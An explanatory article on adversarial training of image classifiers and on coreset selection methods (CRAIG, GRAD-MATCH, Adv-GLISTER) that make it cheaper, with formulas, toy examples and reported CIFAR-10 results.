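# Coreset selection and data pruning for efficient adversarial training

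## What makes adversarial training expensive, and how could fewer examples help?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered the input to fool it. During training, an algorithm alters each image to push the network towards a mistake, and the network then learns from the altered image and its correct label. Altering the images usually takes several times as much computation as learning from them. Coreset selection and data pruning try to save computation by running this procedure on only a selected part of the training data. A coreset is a subset, often with a weight on each example, that stands in for the whole training set, and pruning means discarding the examples that were not selected. Most experiments on these methods use small images, most often from CIFAR-10, which has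 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, change its answer by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Their explanation starts from a linear model whose score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. Shifting each value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by ε*mn*. Each shift is too small to notice, but the effects add up across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

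Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. The loss *L* is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The condition under the "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Each image has its own inner problem, and the solution goes out of date whenever the weights change, so the attack has to run again each time training uses an image. Finding the exact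 maximum is intractable for deep networks, so in practice practitioners approximate it.

The cheapest approximation in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

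This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear within the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which here clips any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. PGD-K is the attack with K such steps. For example, if ε is 8, a pixel with brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random value in that range, say 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 lead to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack changes all the other pixels at the same time. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. They found that the loss levelled off after a few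 steps and that different random starts ended at similar losses, which is some reason to think that a short attack comes close to the maximum.

After the last attack step, the network takes one ordinary training step on the attacked image instead of the clean one. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under idealised conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input is also a valid gradient for the min-max objective. Real networks violate these conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

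### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. The attack has to be part of the number. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. (Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so robustness had a price there too.)

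Even a long PGD attack can overestimate a model's robustness. To make testing more reliable, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss function that still gives a usable gradient when the network is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Models from standard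 adversarial training lost much less accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.0% to 44.0%, so a difference of three points between two papers may reflect only the choice of test. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

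Many of the experiments on data selection use a second training objective, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

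The second term compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the attacked one. This comparison often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives TRADES in that form. The penalty does not use the label *y*, so it also works on unlabelled images. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

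### Counting the cost

The natural unit of cost is a pass: one run of an image forward through the network and one run backward to obtain a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per image per epoch, an epoch being one round through the training data. PGD training needs K passes for the attack and one more for the weight update. With M training examples and E epochs,

$$\text{total passes} \approx (K+1) \times M \times E$$

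*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the same relation as O(NME), where N is the number of passes per example.

With K = 10, one epoch of adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes 500,000 attack passes and 50,000 update passes, while an epoch of ordinary training takes 50,000 passes. Over 100 epochs, adversarial training takes 55 million passes, compared with 5 million for ordinary training. TRADES takes slightly more computation because its weight update runs both the clean and the attacked copy of each image through the network.

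Measured times fit the formula well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed three kinds of adversarial training on the same type of graphics card. PGD-7 took 104.9 seconds per epoch, FGSM took 25.4, and "free" adversarial training, which gets the pixel gradient and the weight gradient from a single pass, took 13.1. Counting passes predicts a ratio of 8 to 2 to 1, and the measured ratio is 8.0 to 1.9 to 1. General estimates of the slowdown relative to standard training vary more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, put it at five to ten times, depending on the number of attack steps, Zhang and colleagues at "more than 10x", and Kaufmann and colleagues at up to thirty times.

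Reducing any of the three factors in the formula reduces the computation needed. Researchers first tried reducing the number of attack steps and encountered a failure that also affects work on data selection.

### Fewer attack steps, and catastrophic overfitting

Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces training to two passes per example. Early attempts produced networks that resisted FGSM but failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues fixed this by starting the single step at a random point in the permitted range. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy under PGD in about 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD-7 code. PGD-7 took only 17.5 minutes with the same network, shorter schedule and low-precision arithmetic, so FGSM accounts for a factor of slightly less than three and the other changes account for the rest.

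They also gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the failure that had defeated earlier attempts. A network in single-step training suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within one epoch, but still resists the single-step attack it trains on. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a case in which, at around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become sharply non-linear within the permitted range. When this happens, the gradient at the starting image no longer points to where the loss is high, so the FGSM step produces a harmless image and the network learns nothing useful from it.

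A random start only postpones this collapse. In their tests it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. The collapse also returns with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed it on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse in their experiments with GradAlign, an extra term in the training loss that keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions throughout the permitted range of perturbations. Others have since removed the projection step and strengthened the perturbation, or started each attack from information saved in earlier epochs. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these remedies and finds that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. A data selection method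 built on FGSM, such as that of Kaufmann and colleagues, inherits the risk of collapse, so if a run ends with no robustness, the choice of examples may not be the cause.

### Fewer epochs, and robust overfitting

Shortening adversarial training sacrifices less than one might expect, because long training harms robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the loss on training images still improves. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On the much larger ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at ε = 4/255.

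Catastrophic overfitting occurs in single-step adversarial training and destroys robustness almost at once. Robust overfitting also occurs in training with strong multi-step attacks, but it develops gradually and usually leaves much of the robustness intact.

Early stopping is a simple fix. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the network from the best epoch. That network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% when the best epoch was chosen using the test images themselves. They also found that plain PGD training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES, which had looked like a clear advance. This affects any claim that a subset "loses almost nothing", because a full-data run measured at its last epoch may be several points below its best, and so easier for a subset to match.

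### Fewer examples

The remaining option is to reduce M, the number of examples. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, argue that this is more general than using FGSM, which suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Training on fewer examples does not alter the attack, so it works with other attack types, and with TRADES, without modification.

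Training can reduce the number of passes either by dropping some examples or by attacking only some of them. Dropping an example removes both its attack passes and its update pass. The second approach, selective perturbation, keeps every example in training and uses the unattacked ones as clean images, which need one pass each. Let the subset fraction *s* be the share of examples that training keeps in the first case and attacks in the second. The average number of passes per original example is then *s*(K + 1) with dropping and *s*K + 1 with selective perturbation. With K = 10 and *s* = 25%, dropping needs 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 passes and selective perturbation needs 0.25 × 10 + 1 = 3.5 passes.

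| Subset fraction | Drop the rest: passes per original example | Leave the rest unattacked: passes per original example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 5.5 (2.0 times faster) | 6.0 (1.8 times faster) |
| 25% | 2.75 (4.0 times faster) | 3.5 (3.1 times faster) |
| 10% | 1.1 (10 times faster) | 2.0 (5.5 times faster) |

Selective perturbation needs at least one pass per example, so its advantage shrinks when the attack already takes little compute. With FGSM and a fraction of 25%, dropping is still four times faster than full training, but selective perturbation is only 1.6 times faster. With selective perturbation, the network gets no direct training in resisting attacks on the unattacked examples, but it still learns from every image and label, which could be very valuable given evidence that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

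These are ideal figures that leave out the computation needed to choose the subset, and actual runs save somewhat less. Kaufmann and colleagues report that training took about 30 minutes on all of CIFAR-10 and about 18 minutes on half of it, a saving of 40% rather than the 50% given by the formula.

Methods also differ in how often they select a subset. Static selection does it once. Kaufmann and colleagues made a single cut at the third epoch because they found that randomly removing data later did not make the final network noticeably more robust. Dynamic selection updates the subset as the network changes. Dolatabadi and colleagues choose a new weighted subset every few epochs, and Li and colleagues do so every 20 epochs. Reselecting can help because an attacked image depends on the network's current weights, so an example that was very useful for training at epoch 10 may be much less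 useful at epoch 60. It also allows examples left out of one subset to enter a later one. But each selection takes time, so the interval between selections affects the total training time.

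## How does gradient matching choose the subset?

Gradient matching searches for a small weighted subset that has nearly the same total gradient as the whole training set. Training data affect a network only through the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, so a training step on such a subset changes the network in nearly the same way as a step on the whole set. Researchers developed the method for ordinary training. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021) adapted it to adversarial training in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, keeping the existing search algorithms and changing only the gradients used as input.

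### The objective

Let Φ<sub>i</sub>(θ) be the loss on training example *i* under attack, and let *g<sub>i</sub>* be its gradient with respect to the weights θ. With M training examples and room for *k* of them in the subset S, the method looks for

$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\, g_j\Big\| \qquad \text{with } |S|\le k$$

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, which is the gradient approximation error. Each selected example has a weight γ<sub>j</sub>, so an example with weight 5 counts as much as five examples do in normal training. After the search, training minimises the weighted sum of the selected examples' losses, and the attack runs only on those examples.

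As a toy example, take a network with two weights and four training examples whose gradients are *g*<sub>1</sub> = (3,0), *g*<sub>2</sub> = (2,1), *g*<sub>3</sub> = (0,2) and *g*<sub>4</sub> = (1,1). The goal is to match their sum, (6,4), using only two of the examples. Adding the first two gradients and doubling the result, to make up for the missing half, gives (10,2), which is about 4.5 away from the target. Doing the same with the first and third gives exactly (6,4).

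With four examples, we can try all six pairs, but trying every way to choose 25,000 images out of 50,000 is infeasible. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019) point out in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* that the problem is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore build the subset greedily, one example at a time.

### What a small error guarantees

In their longer paper, Dolatabadi and colleagues extended to adversarial training a convergence theorem that Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GRAD-MATCH*, had proved for ordinary training. Write L(θ) for the adversarial loss on the full data, θ\* for the weights that minimise it, θ<sub>t</sub> for the weights after *t* steps, and Γ<sub>t</sub> for the gradient approximation error at that step. The theorem assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, that no single example's gradient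 is longer than σ, and that θ<sub>t</sub> stays within a distance Δ of θ\*. It also assumes full gradient descent, where every step uses the whole subset at once. If Γ<sub>avg</sub> is the average of Γ<sub>t</sub> over T steps with learning rate Δ/(σ√T), then

$$\min_{0\le t<T} L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\ \le\ \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\Delta\,\Gamma_{\mathrm{avg}}$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for a convex function, the excess loss L(θ<sub>t</sub>) − L(θ\*) is at most the inner product of the full gradient with θ<sub>t</sub> − θ\*. Training follows the subset's gradient, so the proof splits the full gradient into the subset's gradient plus the discrepancy between the two. The standard analysis of gradient descent bounds the first part's contribution by Δσ/√T. The discrepancy has length Γ<sub>t</sub> and θ<sub>t</sub> − θ\* has length at most Δ, so the second part adds at most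 ΔΓ<sub>t</sub> per step.

Training four times as long halves the first term of the bound. The second term is Δ times the average matching error, and longer training does not reduce it. This is the argument for using the matching error as the selection criterion. If the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola), the first term shrinks like 1/T, and the second becomes a weighted average that weights the error at step *t* in proportion to *t*, so a poor match late in training raises the bound more than an equally poor match early on.

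The proof also assumes that the example weights add up to 1, which fits when L is an average over the data. If L is a sum, as in the objective above, the weights of a good match add up to roughly M. The difference is mostly one of scale, but not every algorithm produces weights with a fixed total.

The larger gap is that a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the first step of the proof fails, and with it any guarantee about how close training gets to the best possible network. A weaker guarantee doesn't need convexity. If the matching error is shorter than the full gradient, the subset's gradient has a positive inner product with the full gradient, and a small enough descent step along it lowers the full-data loss. Even the bad choice that gave (10,2) meets this condition. As the full gradient shrinks during training, the match has to become tighter to give the same guarantee.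 Even then, a sequence of slightly different steps could still lead to a quite different network.

The theorem differs from practice in other ways. Real training uses random minibatches, although Killamsetty and colleagues have a version of their result for stochastic gradient descent, which holds on average over the random draws. The theorem also bounds the training loss at the best step, while the goal is robust accuracy on test images. In robust overfitting, this test accuracy drops while the training loss keeps falling. The bound contains the matching error at every step, but practical methods minimise it only when they choose a new subset, often 20 epochs apart.

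### Why the attack has to come first

In ordinary training, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient at the clean image. In adversarial training the loss is itself a maximum over permitted changes to the image, so the selection algorithm needs the gradient of a maximum. Danskin's theorem, which also justifies the training step on attacked images, provides it. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of ℓ(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of changes δ, where ℓ has a continuous gradient in θ. If a single change δ\* attains the maximum, then

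$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$$

To compute the gradient of the adversarial loss, the algorithm finds the worst-case image, holds it fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient with respect to θ there. The worst-case image shifts when θ changes, but near a maximum that shift has no first-order effect on the loss. Before comparing gradients, the algorithm therefore has to attack every training image, including those it later leaves out.

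Using clean gradients instead could give a very different subset. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's final scores is *p* − *y*, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer written as ones and zeros. In a two-class problem, if the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.98, the clean gradient is (−0.02, 0.02). If an attack lowers that probability to 0.40, the gradient becomes (−0.60, 0.60), which is thirty times as long. The image would barely affect the total gradient in clean matching, although it contributes a great deal to adversarial training.

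Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which neural networks break the theorem's conditions. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. More seriously, PGD finds only an approximate maximiser, and the theorem does not cover the gradient there. If several different changes tie for the maximum, φ may have no gradient, only a slope in each direction.

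The accuracy of the approximation depends on the attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues used ten attack steps for both training and selection in their TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10. In their PGD experiments on the same data, they trained with ten steps but selected with one, so the gradients that the algorithm matched were not quite the ones used in training.

### The extra gradient term in TRADES

TRADES needs more care because its penalty compares two outputs of the same network, and both depend on θ. If the penalty were (*a* − *b*)², where *a* is the output on the attacked image and *b* the output on the clean one, its gradient with respect to θ would be 2(*a* − *b*)∇*a* − 2(*a* − *b*)∇*b*. Treating *b* as a fixed target would drop the second term.

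The same happens with the real penalty. Write D for the measure that compares the two outputs, *f* for the network, and a bar over any output that the calculation holds constant. The gradient for one example is then

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\overline{f(x)}\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\theta D\big(\overline{f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})},f(x)\big)$$

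The first term is the ordinary gradient on the clean image. The second moves the attacked output toward the clean one, and the third moves the clean output toward the attacked one. Unlike the attack in PGD training, the one that produces *x*<sub>adv</sub> maximises D. The selection algorithm still receives one gradient per example and needs no other change.

### CRAIG: minimising an upper bound

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested two search algorithms. The older is CRAIG (Coresets for Accelerating Incremental Gradient Descent), by Mirzasoleiman and colleagues. It replaces the matching error with a quantity that is easier to minimise. Assign every training example to the selected example with the most similar gradient, and let the weight of each selected example be the number of examples assigned to it. By the triangle inequality,

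$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j g_j\Big\|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

The right-hand side is small when every example has a close representative in the subset. Minimising it amounts to clustering the gradients and keeping the most central member of each cluster.

This bound has a property called submodularity, which means that a new example improves the bound less when the subset already contains more examples. A greedy algorithm, which always adds the example that lowers the bound most, therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement for a subset of the same size. Finding the smallest subset that brings the bound below a chosen tolerance is a submodular cover problem, which the same algorithm solves approximately.

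In the toy case, CRAIG's bound and the true error rank the pairs differently:

| Selected pair | CRAIG's bound | Weights | Weighted sum | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.24 | 1 and 3 | (9,3) | 3.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.83 | 2 and 2 | (6,4) | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.41 | 1 and 3 | (6,3) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.41 | 3 and 1 | (6,5) | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.83 | 2 and 2 | (6,4) | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.24 | 1 and 3 | (3,5) | 3.16 |

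Examples 2 and 4 tie as the best single representative. If the greedy algorithm starts with 2, it then adds 3, and if it starts with 4, it adds 1. Either way, it reaches the lowest bound but misses both pairs that match the target exactly, because the bound adds up distances and doesn't account for errors in opposite directions canceling. The bound does rule out the two worst pairs, and its weights always add up to M, which the convergence theorem requires up to a scale factor.

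Mirzasoleiman and colleagues originally wanted a subset whose gradient would match that of the full data for all network weights. For several convex models, such as logistic regression, they bounded the distance between two examples' gradients by a constant times the distance between the inputs, so a single selection before training was enough. They proved that training on the subset converges at the same rate per epoch as training on the full data, to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the matching error. In a deep network, the distances between gradients change as the weights change, so CRAIG has to select again during training.

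### GRAD-MATCH: minimising the error directly

GRAD-MATCH, the method of Killamsetty and colleagues, works on the matching error itself. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that keeps track of a residual, meaning the part of the target that the current subset does not yet reproduce. *PICore* (2025), which uses the algorithm to train networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, gives the steps as follows:

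1. Start with an empty subset and set the residual to the full gradient.
2. Add the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Recompute the weights of all selected examples by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the full gradient.
4. Subtract that sum from the full gradient to get the new residual, and repeat from step 2 until the subset is full.

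In the toy case the residual starts at (6,4). Its inner products with the four gradients are 18, 16, 8 and 10, so the algorithm picks the first example. The best weight is 18/9 = 2, which gives (6,0) and leaves a residual of (0,4). The inner products with the other three gradients are now 4, 8 and 4, so the algorithm adds the third example. The least-squares fit gives both examples a weight of 2, and the residual is zero. The second example's inner product was almost as large as the first's at the start, but it fell from 16 to 4 after the first pick because the two gradients point in similar directions.

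Examples 1 and 2 can also reproduce (6,4), with weights of −2/3 and 4, but the negative weight would train the network to do worse on example 1. *PICore* allows only non-negative weights. With that restriction, the best fit for this pair drops example 1, gives example 2 a weight of 3.2, and leaves an error of 0.9. Killamsetty and colleagues' published pseudocode does not restrict the sign of the weights.

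It does include a penalty on large weights, equal to a constant ρ times the sum of the squared weights. In the squared-error form that *PICore* uses, ρ = 0.5 would lower the two weights in the toy case from 2 to 1.89 and 1.78. The weighted sum would then be (5.68, 3.56) instead of (6, 4), a deliberately worse match. Killamsetty and colleagues found that selection performed poorly with either no penalty or a very strong one, and they settled on ρ = 0.5. They attribute the poor performance without a penalty to overfitting. The same weights stay in use for 20 epochs, and a few heavily weighted examples can match the gradient when they are selected without representing the data for that long.

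GRAD-MATCH can reach a given error with a smaller subset than CRAIG, because CRAIG's objective is an upper bound on the error. However, CRAIG has a much stronger guarantee, although it applies to this looser objective. Killamsetty and colleagues prove that matching pursuit achieves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−ρ/(ρ + *k*G²)) of the best possible value of GRAD-MATCH's objective, where G is the length of the longest gradient. With ρ = 0.5, G = 1 and *k* = 1,500, this fraction is about 0.03%, so the case for GRAD-MATCH at realistic subset sizes is empirical.

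### Making selection affordable

Computing and comparing full gradients for every example would take more time than selection saves. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) tried matching within single minibatches of ordinary training. It notes that finding the exact best subset requires computing every individual gradient first, which would make selection pointless. Practical versions therefore use several shortcuts.

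The algorithms compare only the gradients for the network's last layer. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence that the last layer captures most of the variation in gradient length between examples. Using only the last layer also greatly reduces storage. ResNet-18, a common network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, of which 5,130 are in the last layer when there are ten classes. At four bytes per number, storing complete gradients for 50,000 images would take about 2.2 terabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for the last layer.

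The shortcut also makes a good match too easy to achieve. In the toy case, two examples could match any target in two dimensions. Likewise, without a penalty or sign restriction, matching pursuit over individual images can reproduce a last-layer gradient exactly after at most 5,130 picks, about 10% of CIFAR-10. The other 11 million gradient components may still differ from the target.

In ordinary training, computing last-layer gradients takes little more than a forward pass through the network for each image. Adversarial selection has to attack every image first, and each attack step runs backward through the entire network. Using only last-layer gradients doesn't reduce the computation needed for these attacks.

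**Selecting by class or by batch.** To save memory, Killamsetty and colleagues solve a separate matching problem for each class. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues also select within classes, since their bounds on gradient distances hold only for examples with the same label. A faster alternative divides the data into minibatches and selects whole batches, matching a weighted sum of batch gradients to the full gradient. With batches of B examples, matching pursuit needs B times fewer rounds. Dolatabadi and colleagues used this version in their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, with selection batches of 20 images, which left 2,500 candidates instead of 50,000. Selection is coarser, however, because a batch brings in all its images, useful or not, and averaging makes batches more alike than individual images are. According to *KAKURENBO* (2023), a paper on a rival method that hides some examples during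 training, batch selection works only when the batches are small.

Early in training, the network has learned little, so its gradients are a poor guide to which examples will matter. Both groups therefore begin with a warm start, which is some epochs of training on all the data. Killamsetty and colleagues got their best results in ordinary training by dividing the computation about equally between full-data epochs and subset epochs. Selection had a poor starting point if the warm start was too short, and made little difference if it was too long.

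The warm start accounts for much of the training in the adversarial experiments too. For TRADES on CIFAR-10 with half the data, Dolatabadi and colleagues list a schedule of 100 epochs, 30 of them on all images. Their pseudocode doesn't begin selecting until epoch 60 and is unclear about the epochs in between. The reported training time, 179 minutes compared with 344 for full training, fits a run that skips those epochs. Such a run has 30 full epochs and 40 half-size ones, which together take as much computation as 50 full epochs, and selection adds a little. If so, about 60% of the training computation was spent on the full data, and gradient matching chose the images only for the rest.

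The selected examples and their weights stay fixed for R epochs between selections, although training recomputes the attacks on those images at every step. With a 50% subset and a ten-step attack, training takes 5.5 passes per original image per epoch, and each selection adds ten attack passes and a forward run per original image. Selecting every epoch would bring the total above 15 passes, more than the 11 that full adversarial training needs. With R = 20, the average is about 6 passes per epoch. Using a one-step attack for selection, Dolatabadi and colleagues could refresh the subset every epoch and still train about 1.8 times faster than on the full data.

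If the interval between selections is long, the subset's gradient stops matching the full dataset's closely, because gradients in deep networks can change quickly after a few updates, as Mirzasoleiman and colleagues note. In their ordinary training runs on CIFAR-10, CRAIG's advantage over random selection was larger with small, frequently updated subsets. Early subsets contained many near-duplicates, while later ones represented groups of images that were harder to learn. Killamsetty and colleagues compared intervals of 5, 10 and 20 epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A 10% subset with R = 20 was about as accurate as a 5% subset with R = 5 and took less time, so they made 20 the default.

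*KAKURENBO* criticises this arrangement because the network trains on only the same subset until the next selection. It also considers GRAD-MATCH impractical for training spread over many machines, because the machines would have to exchange gradients for every selection. The adversarial experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues each ran on a single graphics card, so they do not test that objection.

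### Adv-GLISTER: choosing examples that help on held-out data

Matching the full gradient makes full-data training the standard to imitate. An alternative is to ask which examples would most improve the network on images outside the training set. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, in *GLISTER*, take this approach for ordinary training. They set aside a validation set and look for the subset S such that a network trained on S has the lowest validation loss:

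$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ L_V\big(\theta_S\big),\qquad \theta_S=\arg\min_\theta L_T(\theta,S)$$

Here L<sub>T</sub> is the training loss and L<sub>V</sub> is the validation loss. Solving this exactly would require training a new network for every candidate subset. GLISTER replaces each full training run with a single gradient step from the current weights. It then uses a first-order approximation to estimate that adding an example *e* lowers the validation loss by about η *g<sub>e</sub>* · *g<sub>V</sub>*, where η is the learning rate and *g<sub>V</sub>* is the gradient of the validation loss. An example scores highly if a training step on it would also reduce the validation loss. When GLISTER also uses only last-layer gradients, selection for a deep network often takes about as long as one epoch of full training.

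Li and colleagues made an adversarial version, Adv-GLISTER, which measures validation loss on attacked images. They hold out 10% of the original training data for validation, which on CIFAR-10 leaves 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. The worst-case validation images depend on θ<sub>S</sub>, and therefore on the candidate subset. But under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, attacks computed at the current weights still give the correct first-order change in the adversarial validation loss, so again each candidate doesn't need a new attack. Li and colleagues also tested Adv-GRAD-MATCH, which matches gradients computed on attacked images in the same way as the method of Dolatabadi and colleagues.

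The toy case shows how the two aims can lead to different choices. Suppose the validation gradient is (6,4), the same as the training sum. The four examples then score 18, 16, 8 and 10, so GLISTER picks the first and second. Their unweighted sum is (5,1), whose inner product with (6,4) is 34. The first and third examples, which can match the full gradient exactly, have an unweighted sum of (3,2) and an inner product of 26. For one small step, GLISTER's pair lowers the validation loss more. But it moves the network mostly along the first coordinate, and doubling its sum gives the (10,2) that missed the target by 4.5. The full greedy version recomputes the validation gradient after each pick, which can correct some of this imbalance because the first pick usually leaves less to gain in its own direction. Killamsetty and colleagues recompute it less often to save time on small networks.

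GLISTER aims more directly at performance on new data than gradient matching does. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, describes gradient matching as approximating the direction of the training update, so any benefit on new data is indirect. This difference matters somewhat in adversarial training, because a perfect imitation of full-data training would also reproduce its robust overfitting. However, GLISTER optimizes only one step ahead, doesn't weight examples individually, and takes a tenth of the data out of training. The target can also be changed without changing the search method. GRAD-MATCH can match the gradient of a validation set instead of the training set, which Killamsetty and colleagues do when some classes have far fewer training examples than others.

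## What did the tests of gradient-matched subsets find?

Dolatabadi and colleagues roughly halved adversarial training time on CIFAR-10 by training on a gradient-matched half of the images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3 points, while robust accuracy changed by anywhere from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.8. The gains are probably due largely to weak full-data results. Li and colleagues kept less of CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack as well as PGD, and found losses of six to eight points.

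### Same schedule, fewer examples

In their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues used the same learning rates, number of epochs and other settings for the subsets as for the full data, so that only the training data differed. They think tuning the settings for the subsets might have improved the results. Each subset run began with a warm start on all the images, then used the batch version of CRAIG or GRAD-MATCH. Besides ResNet-18, they trained WideResNet-28-10, which has more than three times as many weights. They also used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

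The test attack on CIFAR-10 was PGD-50 with ε = 8/255, steps of 1/255 and ten random restarts. On ImageNet-100, ε was 4/255. On SVHN, both training and testing used PGD with a limit of 80/255 on the Euclidean length of the whole change, rather than on the change to each pixel value. None of these tests used AutoAttack. The table gives the results for GRAD-MATCH, with the full-data figure first in each pair.

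| Network and objective | Data and subset fraction | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | CIFAR-10, 50% | 85.4 → 83.1 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 344 → 179 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | CIFAR-10, 50% | 83.1 → 80.7 | 41.4 → 45.2 | 293 → 148 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10, 50% | 86.8 → 84.5 | 45.1 → 47.8 | 2,060 → 1,032 |
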